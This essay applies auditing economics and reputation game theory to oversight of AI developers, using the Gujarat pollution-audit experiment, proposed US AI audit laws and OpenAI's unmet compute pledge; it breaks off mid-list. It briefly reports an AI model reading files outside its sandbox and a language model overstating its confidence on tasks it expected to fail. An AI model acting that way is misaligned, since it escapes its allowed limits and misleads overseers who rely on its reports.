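The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of factories with high pollution potential since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors that filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less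 than it usually cost to take the readings, which suggests that auditors often did not take them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. A random half of the factories kept the old system, and the other half had four changes:

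- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

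Late in the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at factories under the old system, where auditors did not expect them.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Auditors under the old system tended to report readings just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The reform lowered the auditors' share to 39%, but only 14% of the back-checks fell in that range, so some false reporting continued.

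Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories with reformed audits, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors.

Around six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system, and the dirtiest factories had improved most. These factories had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities such as electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

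These figures show roughly how payment can affect an auditor's detection rate. If auditors never reported a clean factory as dirty, they exposed about 35% of excessive readings under the old system and 86% under the new one. In the earlier deterrence example, with every claim audited, this increase would reduce the fine needed to deter a lie worth 80 from about 149 to 13.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

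Back-checks would be the hardest part to copy for AI, because two competent teams could disagree about whether a model can replace a weapons specialist, whereas a second team measuring the same chimney ten days later can expect a similar reading. They would work better for internal practices. For example, a second auditor could draw a new sample of monitoring logs and check whether it contains the same number of missed problems.

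### Certifiers that reveal very little

An auditor can leave readers uninformed without lying. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) models a certifier that learns the quality of sellers' goods and chooses how much to tell buyers. In a range of settings, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

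The four developers from the unravelling example, worth 90, 70, 50 and 30, show why. Suppose the certifier charges every developer the same price. If it gives all four the same certificate, outsiders value each at the average of 60. They would assume that a developer without a certificate was the worst, worth 30, so each developer will pay up to 30 for a certificate, and the certifier earns 120. If it published their true values instead, outsiders would value the developers without a certificate at the average of that group. The weakest developer would not pay, and the certifier could earn at most 60, half as much, for instance by charging the other three 20 each.

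Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, but in Gujarat competition helped push fees below the cost of honest work. The results differ because certifiers in Lizzeri's model can withhold information but cannot lie, whereas auditors in Gujarat could invent readings for clients that wanted a favourable report. Competition among AI auditors is more likely to help if someone checks their reports and readers understand how their certificates differ.

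According to *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), sellers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals almost nothing. But they also have no reason to improve, so this argument for revealing little weakens when quality depends on effort, as much of AI safety does. In Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001), where the seller chooses its quality, a certifier raises quality, but not to the level sellers would choose if buyers could see quality for themselves.

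### Paying AI auditors to stay vigilant

Bova and others compare two ways for a government to reward private auditors of AI companies in *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper they developed into a 2024 article. The first, a bounty, pays an auditor for each unsafe company it catches. Under the second, which they call vigilant incentives, the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it discovers wrongdoing at a company the auditor was responsible for.

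Bounties work well when many companies are unsafe, but some companies may behave safely only when their auditor is thorough. Suppose a thorough audit costs 3 more than a lax one and catches 80% of unsafe companies, while a lax audit catches none. If the bounty is 10 and half of all companies are unsafe regardless of the auditor, the expected bounty from a thorough audit is 4, which exceeds the extra cost. If only a fifth are unsafe regardless, the expected bounty is 1.6, and auditors become lax. Companies that adapt to their auditor can then be unsafe without being caught.

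Now suppose the government pays every auditor 10 in advance and has a 40% chance of discovering what a lax auditor missed. When a company adapts to its auditor, a lax auditor loses an average of 4, while a thorough one keeps its payment because the company behaves safely. Thoroughness is therefore worth the extra 3 even though the auditor never catches anyone.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the government discovering faults that auditors miss, which back-checks would help it do. The government should also take back the payment only when the auditor failed to report a fault, because auditors would have a reason to hide faults if reporting them meant losing the fee.

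### When missed audits suggest a weak inspector

An honest auditor may still lack the people or powers to carry out an audit. Even METR has only six people inside Anthropic. A developer may not know how much capacity an auditor has, but it can guess from how often audits happen.

*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) models what happens when a firm makes this guess. The firm either always complies with the rules or breaks them whenever doing so benefits it, much like a careful or careless developer. The inspector is either weak or able. A weak inspector audits at a low, fixed rate, while an able one chooses how hard to try and audits more often than a weak one even at low effort. Neither side can see the other's type. In each period, both observe one of three outcomes: no audit, a clean audit, or an exposed violation, which ends the relationship.

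Suppose a weak inspector audits in 10% of periods, while an able one trying its hardest audits in 60%. If the firm thinks the inspector is weak with probability 0.3, it expects an audit with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45. The probability of no audit in a period is 0.9 with a weak inspector and 0.4 with an able one. By Bayes' rule, each period without an audit therefore multiplies the odds that the inspector is weak by 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25. The last column of the table applies the earlier deterrence condition to a lie worth 80, with a detection rate of 0.5.

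| Periods without an audit | Belief that the inspector is weak | Expected audit rate | Fine needed in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 276 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 371 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 541 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 785 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1,049 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 1,260 |

Neither kind of inspector has changed its behaviour, but after five silent periods the firm is nearly sure that it faces a weak one. It is usually right, because a weak inspector has a 59% chance of missing faults in five audits in a row, and an able one has a 1% chance. When the firm is wrong, the able inspector is already trying as hard as it can, so it cannot correct the mistake with more effort.

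With a fine of 320, one missed audit would make the lie profitable in that period. A careless firm might still comply because, if exposed, it would also lose all its future gains from the relationship. Lukyanov proves that if the inspector initially thinks the firm is likely enough to be careless, a long enough run of consecutive missed audits leads every careless firm to break the rules, even though every able inspector tries its hardest. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. The inspector keeps trying because a missed audit gives the inspector no information about the firm, and so no reason to trust it more.

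After five silent periods, one clean audit would reduce the believed probability that the inspector is weak from 0.96 to 0.80 and raise the expected audit rate from 0.12 to 0.20. Two more silent periods would almost cancel this effect. The clean audit also makes the firm look more careful. If the inspector initially put the probability that the firm is careful at 0.4 and knew that all careless firms were breaking the rules, a clean audit with a detection rate of 0.5 would raise that probability to 0.57.

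Later silence does not reverse this second change. After enough clean audits, the conditions that guarantee the trap no longer hold. The theorem then no longer determines what careless firms do, though they may still not comply.

The theorem also does not show that firms are likely to enter the trap, since a clean audit or an exposed violation may come first. In one of Lukyanov's examples, where the firm values next period's profits at 90% of this period's, the proof guarantees the trap only after 575 consecutive missed audits. It shows only that the chance of such a run is at least about 1 in 220,000. The trap could begin much sooner, but the proof cannot establish when.

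The model also ends when the inspector exposes a violation, whereas an AI developer caught in a false claim would probably pay a fine and stay in business. Lukyanov notes that covering this case would require a different model.

The trap applies better to regulators with no fixed schedule than to the yearly audits that Illinois will require. If weak and able auditors all have to come once a year, developers can't infer an auditor's capacity from the visits alone, but they can still learn from what the auditor finds. Lukyanov discusses an earlier model by Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou in which fraud escalates as a monitor repeatedly finds nothing.

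SB 53 has apparently led to no findings. Developers could take this to mean that the California attorney general's office lacks the specialists to investigate safety claims, or that it has found nothing to punish. The lawsuit against OpenAI in November was some evidence that the office can investigate, at least after an incident is already public.

Lukyanov also compares inspection systems that start with the same average audit rate. If the weak inspector's rate rises from 10% to 24% while the able inspector's falls from 60% to 54%, the firm's initial estimate of the probability of an audit stays at 0.45. After five periods without an audit, however, its estimate is 0.29 instead of 0.12. This gives AI regulators a reason to pay for a shared team that could help whichever office is short of specialists, even if the best-equipped office loses some staff.

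### Who would choose, pay and oversee AI auditors

Several arrangements for auditing AI developers took shape in 2026. The table compares them with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who oversees the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory | State regulator |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Random draw | Central fund | State regulator, with back-checks |
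| California's SB 813 | Presumably the developer, since the scheme is voluntary | Presumably the developer | State agency |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer, but not according to the result | No licence, but the auditor must be competent and independent |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | Developer, from licensed organisations | Presumably the developer | US Commerce Department |
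| White House accord | Company | Presumably the company | No outside body; a board committee receives the reports |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day, according to CIO Dive. A California State Senate press release describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework, in force from 1 January 2027, for independent verification organisations that assess AI models. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct it. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, would have created a commission to write assessment standards and develop procedures for suspending auditors.

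AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the 2025 version of the bill covered only audits required by state law. If the final law kept that limit, the registry's rules may have little effect on frontier developers at first, because SB 53 does not require an audit.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would require developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess continuously whether their precautions are adequate. This organisation would report to the Commerce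 Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hold back a bad report.

The bill forbids the yearly auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. These rules would prevent an explicit deal, but the auditor may still hope to be rehired, and the developer could hire someone else the following year.

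The rules for revoking a licence are closer to vigilant incentives. The department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if a model the organisation had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of risk. The organisation could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. It would therefore have a reason to report faults early, as long as someone would otherwise discover them.

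The bill defines acceptable precautions as those adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A lenient verifier could defend almost any conclusion under that definition. The bill does not specifically require the department to write rules on back-checks, although the department could add them if it considered them reasonably necessary.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the audit industry remained independent. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

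The voluntary White House accord is weaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Donald Trump. Each company promises four layers of oversight: its own controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives both the internal and external reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

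The board committee gives the auditor someone to report to besides the managers responsible for a launch. But the directors answer to shareholders, who bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. The four clauses, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), do not mention publishing the auditors' reports.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but the accord does not name a common auditor or a single method of testing. If these meetings grew into an industry standards body, its members would know more about frontier models than most regulators do, but they would also write the tests that their own auditors apply. They could favour standards they all already meet, and the resulting certificate would reveal as little as one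 from Lizzeri's monopolist.

### The case for private verifiers

Supporters of private verification argue that governments cannot hire enough experts to do the work themselves. Policy Gradients, a publication that favours the FRONTIER Act, expects a market for licensed verifiers to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and staff of government AI institutes. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In their proposal, the government sets the objectives, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve them. Each regulator would build a record that others could use to judge it.

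This approach could also reduce the risk of a capacity trap, since developers have far more money than a state inspector and could pay for regular audits. Competing verifiers might try different methods, which would be useful while nobody knows the best way to audit a frontier developer.

The main objection is that developers might choose verifiers for their leniency. A verifier's record would show leniency only if someone found the faults it had missed, and catastrophic failures are too rare to expose them in time. Former employees of AI companies have the expertise that auditors lack, but they may also hold shares in their old employers or hope to return. A licensing authority may be reluctant to revoke a licence when only two or three organisations can do the work, so the threat of revocation may be a weak deterrent.

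Gujarat's reform addressed auditors' leniency without replacing private auditors. A similar system for AI could charge developers a levy and have the Commerce Department randomly assign a licensed verifier to each developer. The department would have to match verifiers to claims, since an expert in computer security could not judge whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the CB-2 threshold. For some claims, only one team may be qualified, which would rule out random assignment.

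## How a safety reputation is built and spent over time

An audit describes a developer at one point in time, but investors and users deal with the developer for years, and every audit, incident and kept promise changes what they expect of it. Economists define a player's reputation as what outsiders currently believe about its type (Wolitzky, 2024, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*). In the running example, an untested developer has a reputation of 0.4, which is the probability outsiders assign to its being careful.

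### Belief after repeated tests

Suppose an independent evaluator tests a developer's safeguards every quarter. Careful developers always pass, and careless ones pass half the time. By Bayes' rule, each pass doubles the odds that the developer is careful. If the test is so easy that careless developers pass 95% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.05.

| Tests passed in a row | Belief if careless developers pass 50% of the time | Belief if they pass 95% of the time |
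|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.53 |
| 20 | Above 0.999 | 0.65 |

Four passes on the harder test raise belief above 0.9. The easier test would take 51, or nearly 13 years of quarterly testing.

A reputation usually falls faster than it rises. Suppose careful developers pass 98% of audits and careless ones pass 95%. A single failure then lowers an observer's belief that a developer is careful from 0.4 to 0.21, and the developer needs about 30 passes to return to 0.4.

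In the table, every pass counts as new evidence, but running the same jailbreak test twenty times on one model would mostly repeat the first result. The table also uses a fixed pass rate for careless developers, but a developer that knows outsiders are counting its passes can be careful for a while.

### Acting carefully for a while

David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts' *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982) explain when building a reputation is worthwhile. Both papers address a puzzle about a chain store that faces a possible rival in one town after another. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market, but it might scare off later rivals. In the last town there are no later rivals, so the store would share. A price war in the second-to-last town would therefore scare nobody, so the store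 would share there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town.

The two papers showed that a little doubt overturns this conclusion. If rivals think there is even a small chance that the store always fights, a store that cares only about profit will fight too, to preserve that doubt. Rivals then stay away until the last few towns.

A careless developer can exploit customers' doubt about whether it is careful in the same way. Suppose customers' trust is worth 20 a year to a developer, and delivering the safety it advertises costs 12 a year. At the end of each year, customers learn whether it delivered, and they trust it for the next year if they think it is more likely than not to deliver. Careful developers always deliver, careless ones deliver only when that is profitable, and everyone knows the relationship will end after ten years.

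| Year | Careless developers that deliver | Belief at the start of the year | Customers trust the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | All | 0.40 | Always |
| 9 | Two-thirds | 0.40 | Always |
| 10 | None | 0.50, if it has always delivered | 60% of the time |

In year 10, a careless developer has no future trust to protect, so it doesn't deliver and saves the cost of 12. In year 9, if every careless developer delivered, customers' belief that a developer is careful would stay at 0.4, and they would trust nobody in year 10. If no other careless developer delivered, one that did would pass as careful and earn 20 in year 10 for a cost of 12. In equilibrium, two-thirds of careless developers deliver in year 9, which raises customers' belief that a developer with a clean record is careful to exactly 0.5. Customers then trust these developers 60% of the time, so delivering in year 9 earns an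 average of 12 in year 10, equal to its cost.

Customers therefore expect all developers to deliver through year 8 and 80% of them to deliver in year 9. A careless developer that cut corners in year 5 would save 12 but lose 44 in later profits.

For eight years, even careless developers provide the safety they promised, so customers learn nothing about which developers are careful. If the initial belief were 0.1 instead of 0.4, careless developers would start breaking that promise four years before the end. Wolitzky explains that the length of this final phase does not depend on how long the whole relationship lasts.

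Companies seldom know which year will be their last, but a large enough one-time gain can have the same effect as a known end date. Suppose the relationship could continue indefinitely and the developer values next year's profits at 90% of this year's. Keeping customers' trust earns it 8 a year after the cost of delivering, so its profits from next year onward are worth 72 today. It would not give those up to save 12 by failing to deliver, but it would for a single gain above 72. Such a gain might come from a share sale that closes before anyone can check the developer's claims, or from a lead over rivals so large that it no longer needs customers' trust.

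Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) warned that sellers in online marketplaces could build a reputation quickly, intending to exploit it for profit. For the same reason, an AI developer's record of accurate statements about minor matters is limited evidence of what it would say when it had far more to gain from lying.

The calculation also assumes that customers always notice when a developer fails to deliver. If they notice less than about 17% of the time, the expected loss from cutting corners is below 12, and a careless developer has no reason to behave well even in an ordinary year.

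### How long outsiders can remain distrustful

A developer may behave well from the start and still be distrusted. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a limit on how long such distrust can last. Their result assumes that outsiders see at least a small chance that the developer is a "committed type", one that would behave well whatever it could gain by behaving badly.

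Suppose this probability is 0.1. Outsiders see what the developer does in each period, and they trust it when they think it is at least 80% likely to behave well. If the developer always behaves well, they will distrust it in at most ten periods.

The proof uses only Bayes' rule. In a period of distrust, outsiders think good conduct less than 80% likely. A committed developer was certain to behave well, so seeing good conduct multiplies the probability that the developer is committed by more than 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Ten such increases take the probability from 0.1 to at least 0.93. An eleventh would take it above 1, which is impossible. In general, the number of distrustful periods cannot exceed

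log(initial probability of a committed type) ÷ log(confidence needed for trust)

| Confidence outsiders need before they trust | Most periods of distrust if the initial probability is 0.1 | If it is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 6 |
| 80% | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 229 | 458 |

Outsiders who start out ten times as sceptical need at most about twice as long to trust a developer, but demanding near-certainty lengthens the wait much more. People who could die in a catastrophe might reasonably want 99% confidence. If they observed the developer once a quarter, it might have to wait 57 years for their trust, even if it always behaved well.

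These numbers are upper limits, and the distrustful periods need not come first or in a row. As Wolitzky points out, steady good conduct convinces outsiders that the good conduct will continue, but not necessarily that the developer is committed to it. A careless developer that imitates a committed one for long enough gets the same trust.

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, the developer must also be patient enough to pay for good conduct before anyone rewards it. In the worst case, a developer with the yearly costs above would pay 12 a year for ten years without being trusted and then earn 8 a year. If it values next year's money at 90% of this year's, the first ten years cost it 78 and the later profits are worth 28. If it values next year's money at 98%, the cost is 110 and the profits are worth 327. A young company that may run out of money is therefore less likely to invest in a reputation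 than an established one.

A customer who refuses to buy never sees how the company would have treated them. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) describes a purchase game in which customers can stay away forever for this reason, however well the company would have behaved. An independent test would help a new AI developer in this position, because outsiders would learn something even if nobody bought its product.

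The bound also assumes that each outsider cares only about the current period. A regulator that expects to supervise a developer for decades may suspect that the developer will behave well only until supervision is relaxed. Good conduct under supervision cannot dispel that suspicion, because a developer with such a plan would behave the same way.

### When outsiders see only test results

In 1992, Fudenberg and Levine extended their result to cases where outsiders see only an imperfect sign of what the long-lived player did. A patient player can still build a reputation, but it may take much longer.

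Suppose that good conduct always passes a test and bad conduct passes 95% of the time. Outsiders who think good conduct is 80% likely then expect a pass 99% of the time. A pass multiplies the probability they assign to a committed type by only 1.01, compared with 1.25 if bad conduct always failed, and the limit on distrustful periods rises from 10 to 229.

If good conduct also sometimes fails the test, bad luck can prolong distrust, so the limit applies only to the average number of distrustful periods. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, high effort produces a good result two-thirds of the time and low effort one-third of the time. For customers who need 50% confidence and start with a probability of 0.1, the limit is 3 periods if they can see the effort itself, and an average of about 41 if they can see only the results. Imperfect observation can also cause reputations to disappear in the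 long run.

More accurate tests help careful developers as well as their customers, because careful developers spend less time paying for safety measures that nobody gives them credit for.

### Working to avoid looking incompetent

In the models so far, a company gains by imitating a better type. In Mailath and Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), a company instead works hard so that customers will not mistake it for a worse one. The title of their 1998 paper sums up this idea, *Your reputation is who you're not, not who you'd like to be*.

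In the 2001 model, an incompetent firm never makes an effort, and a competent firm can choose to. Effort makes a good result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Customers see only the results and pay what they expect the product to be worth.

A strong reputation can remove a firm's reason to make an effort. Suppose a firm gets a good result 90% of the time with effort and 50% of the time without it. If customers are 99% sure that the firm is competent and working, a bad result lowers their belief only to 95%, so the firm loses little by being lazy. Customers foresee this and will not pay much for the reputation, which leaves a competent firm with no reason to build it. In the version of their model in which firms never change, Mailath and Samuelson find that competent firms never make an effort if behaviour depends only on current reputation.

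Customers' fear that the firm has changed restores its incentive to work. Suppose there is a 10% chance each period that a new firm has quietly taken over, and that half of new firms are incompetent. Even after a long run of good results, customers' belief that the firm is competent stays just below 90%, and a bad result lowers it to 62%. This fall is about seven times the earlier one, so a competent firm keeps working if the effort required is small enough.

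Changes short of a takeover can also raise doubt about whether a developer is still careful. Mailath and Samuelson mention the loss of a key employee, an example that applies easily to AI developers. A new model or a revised safety policy can raise the same doubt, so a careful developer has a reason to keep proving itself.

The incentive to invest also depends on how outsiders learn about quality. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's *Reputation for Quality* (2013), which Wolitzky (2024) summarises in *Reputation in Markets*, compares two cases. If customers learn from breakdowns that prove low quality, firms with good reputations keep investing because they have the most to lose, and firms that have had a breakdown stop. If customers learn from breakthroughs that prove high quality, firms with poor reputations invest the most, and firms that have just had a breakthrough invest less.

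Outsiders learn about AI safety mostly from failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A developer with a damaged reputation may therefore gain nothing by improving unless it can show outsiders that it has improved, for example by passing a demanding audit.

There is some evidence that breakdowns are expensive in other markets. Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* uses share-price reactions to recalls to estimate that reputation accounts for 8.3% of a firm's value. In the estimated model, a recall lowers the price of the firm's product, which then recovers steadily until the next defect. For a company worth $2 trillion, 8.3% would be $166 billion, far more than any fine under the laws described earlier. However, nobody has shown that the percentage applies to AI developers. Customers also usually hear about recalls, but they may never learn that a claim about internal monitoring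 was false.

Even when outsiders discover a false claim, they have to guess whether the developer lied or was mistaken. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which AI agents state their confidence before a user decides whether to delegate a task. If users believed that agents always reported honestly, they would see a failure as an honest mistake, so a dishonest agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation for honesty. Fully honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium in the paper's two-period game. In an experiment, a language model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

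A developer can excuse a false safety claim as an honest mistake, and sometimes that will be true. Outsiders who accept the excuse should still consider the developer less competent and rely less on its next claim.

### When an honest act looks like a careless one

Concern for reputation can also make an honest party behave worse. Ely and Välimäki (2003) show this in *Bad Reputation* with another car-repair example. A car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic gets the same payoff as the customer, say 1 for the right repair and −2 for the wrong one. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. Later customers can see which repairs the mechanic made, but not whether the cars needed them.

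Each time an honest mechanic replaces an engine, he looks more like a bad one, and after enough replacements in a row, customers would stop coming. When one more replacement would end his business, he will do a tune-up even on a car that needs a new engine, because this proves that he is not the bad type. Customers anticipate this, so they stop coming one replacement earlier. The honest mechanic then faces the same temptation one replacement before that, and the reasoning repeats back to the first customer.

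With these payoffs, an honest mechanic who values next period's income at more than 75% of this period's never gets any work, even if bad mechanics are rare. This version of the result assumes customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that assumption, he may get some work, but the gains to him and his customers approach zero as he becomes more patient. If he did not care about the future, he would make the right repair every time, and customers would hire him as long as bad mechanics were rare enough.

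Ely and Välimäki also find that these losses can be avoided if every party has long-run objectives. According to Wolitzky, they can also be avoided if enough mechanics make the right repair regardless of their reputation. With the payoffs above, customers would always hire if more than a third of mechanics did this.

A developer that discovers a serious failure in its own model faces a similar choice. Reporting it would help others protect themselves, but careless developers have more failures, so a report may look like a sign of carelessness. Suppose careful developers have a serious failure in 20% of quarters and always report it, while careless developers have one in 60% of quarters. The effect of a report on a developer's reputation then depends on what share of their failures careless developers report.

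| Failures that careless developers report | Belief after a report | Belief after a quarter without one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| One-third | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| None | 1 | 0.35 |

If careless developers report everything, a careful developer's valuation is 31 lower after a report than after silence, because each 0.1 of belief adds 8 to the valuation. A developer that cared about the public, but not enough to accept that loss, would hide the failure. If other careful developers also hid their failures, a report would look even worse, as in the mechanic's problem.

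If careless developers hide all their failures, reporting a failure proves that a developer is careful. Some careless developers would then report failures too, until reporting no longer improved anyone's reputation. Reporting therefore harms a careful developer's reputation only when careless developers report more than a third of their failures or cannot keep them secret.

A break-in at another company is hard to hide because the victim may reveal it. Admitting to one is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and outsiders may fairly take it as a sign of weak safeguards. Admitting to a failure that only the developer could have found is better evidence of honesty. Anthropic's report that Mythos 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox was closer to this second case, although an outside partner had seen the incident. Outsiders who punish both kinds of report equally will hear less about the failures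 that are easiest to hide.

An AI developer is unlikely to lose all its business, as the mechanic does. For that to happen, customers would have to stop buying from a developer that reported too many failures, and OpenAI's sales grew after the Hugging Face attack. But in one respect a developer has more reason than the mechanic to hide the truth, because most of the harm from a hidden failure may fall on other people, while the mechanic suffers as much as the customer from a wrong repair.

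A regulator or evaluator that works with a developer for years could examine how each failure arose and how the developer found it. A developer that found ten flaws by searching thoroughly would then look better than one that found two by accident. Confidential reports to governments, which Kolt and colleagues recommend for the most sensitive information, would also let developers admit failures without immediately losing customers.

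### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a researcher, led it. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. This looked like a costly signal, because chips that run alignment experiments cannot train or run products at the same time.

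*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never gave it that much. The team's quarterly budgets were far smaller, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. In April 2026, Tech Brew reported on a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it would get 5% a year for four years, 20% every year, or most of the computing power in the final year. A share of 1% to 2% would fall short of the first two schedules, but OpenAI could defend it under the third. That defence became much weaker in May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year and reassigned its roughly 25 members. OpenAI could have used the promised computing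 power for alignment work elsewhere, but none of the reporting suggests that it did.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. When Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied publicly that they were grateful to him and that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They described an approach based more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. As Kahn reported it, their reply did not address the 20%.

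The clearest harm to OpenAI was the loss of staff. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that eight more researchers had left by August, including another co-founder, John Schulman. The broken promise was probably only part of the reason. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage worsened after that dispute, while another said it had existed from the start. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, said he left in April 2024 because he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle advanced AI responsibly.

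The effect on public trust is harder to separate from OpenAI's other troubles. In June 2025 two non-profit watchdogs published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of evidence questioning the company's leadership and commitment to safety (Fortune, 2025). Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos in which senior colleagues accused Altman of deception. The accusations covered much more than the computing pledge, so it is not possible to tell from them how much that pledge alone damaged trust.

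OpenAI does not appear to have lost funds either. Its revenue was still growing quickly more than two years after the team closed, and it could also use the chips it did not give to the team.

The pledge had been public for ten months before Kahn's article appeared. His sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, so outsiders might easily have waited longer for the information. Like Anthropic's pledge to pause, OpenAI's left the company to decide what it had promised. A yearly minimum would have given outsiders something definite to check, and an auditor with access to the quarterly budgets could have told them within months whether OpenAI was meeting it.

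## Whether careless developers can pass as careful indefinitely

OpenAI's broken promise of computing power became public within a year, but a careless developer would want to keep a good reputation for as long as it stays in business. Its ability to do so depends on what outsiders see and how long they keep looking.

### Three kinds of pooling

Careful and careless developers can resemble each other in three ways:

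- They make the same claims, for example that they monitor all internal use of their models.
- They behave in the same way, so both actually run the monitoring.
- Outsiders hold the same beliefs about them, for example that each is careful with probability 0.4.

Developers can be alike in their claims, their conduct or how much outsiders trust them without being alike in all three. A law that requires every developer to publish a safety framework makes their claims more alike but may not change their conduct. Two developers can also behave identically while outsiders trust only the one with the longer record.

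Pooling on careful conduct, where careless developers behave as careful ones do, is good for the public. In the earlier ten-year example, careless developers delivered the safety they advertised through year 8, so the public was as safe in those years as if every developer had been careful.

The worry is that customers will trust careless developers as much as careful ones. Suppose delivering the advertised safety costs a developer 12 a year and customers cannot tell who delivers it. A careful developer then ends each year 12 worse off than a careless one, and some customers pay for safety they do not get. This harmful form of pooling is persistent if it lasts through many rounds of claims, tests and incidents.

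### Why a false reputation should eventually fail

The main theorem on this question comes from Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. A long-lived player faces a series of customers who each stay for one period. The player is either committed to one way of behaving or does whatever pays best. For AI, these correspond to a careful and a careless developer. The theorem has five main premises:

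1. The developer's type never changes.
2. Customers see only a noisy public result, such as a test score. Either result can follow from either conduct, so no single result proves anything.
3. Conduct affects how often each result occurs, so a long enough record would show how the developer usually behaves.
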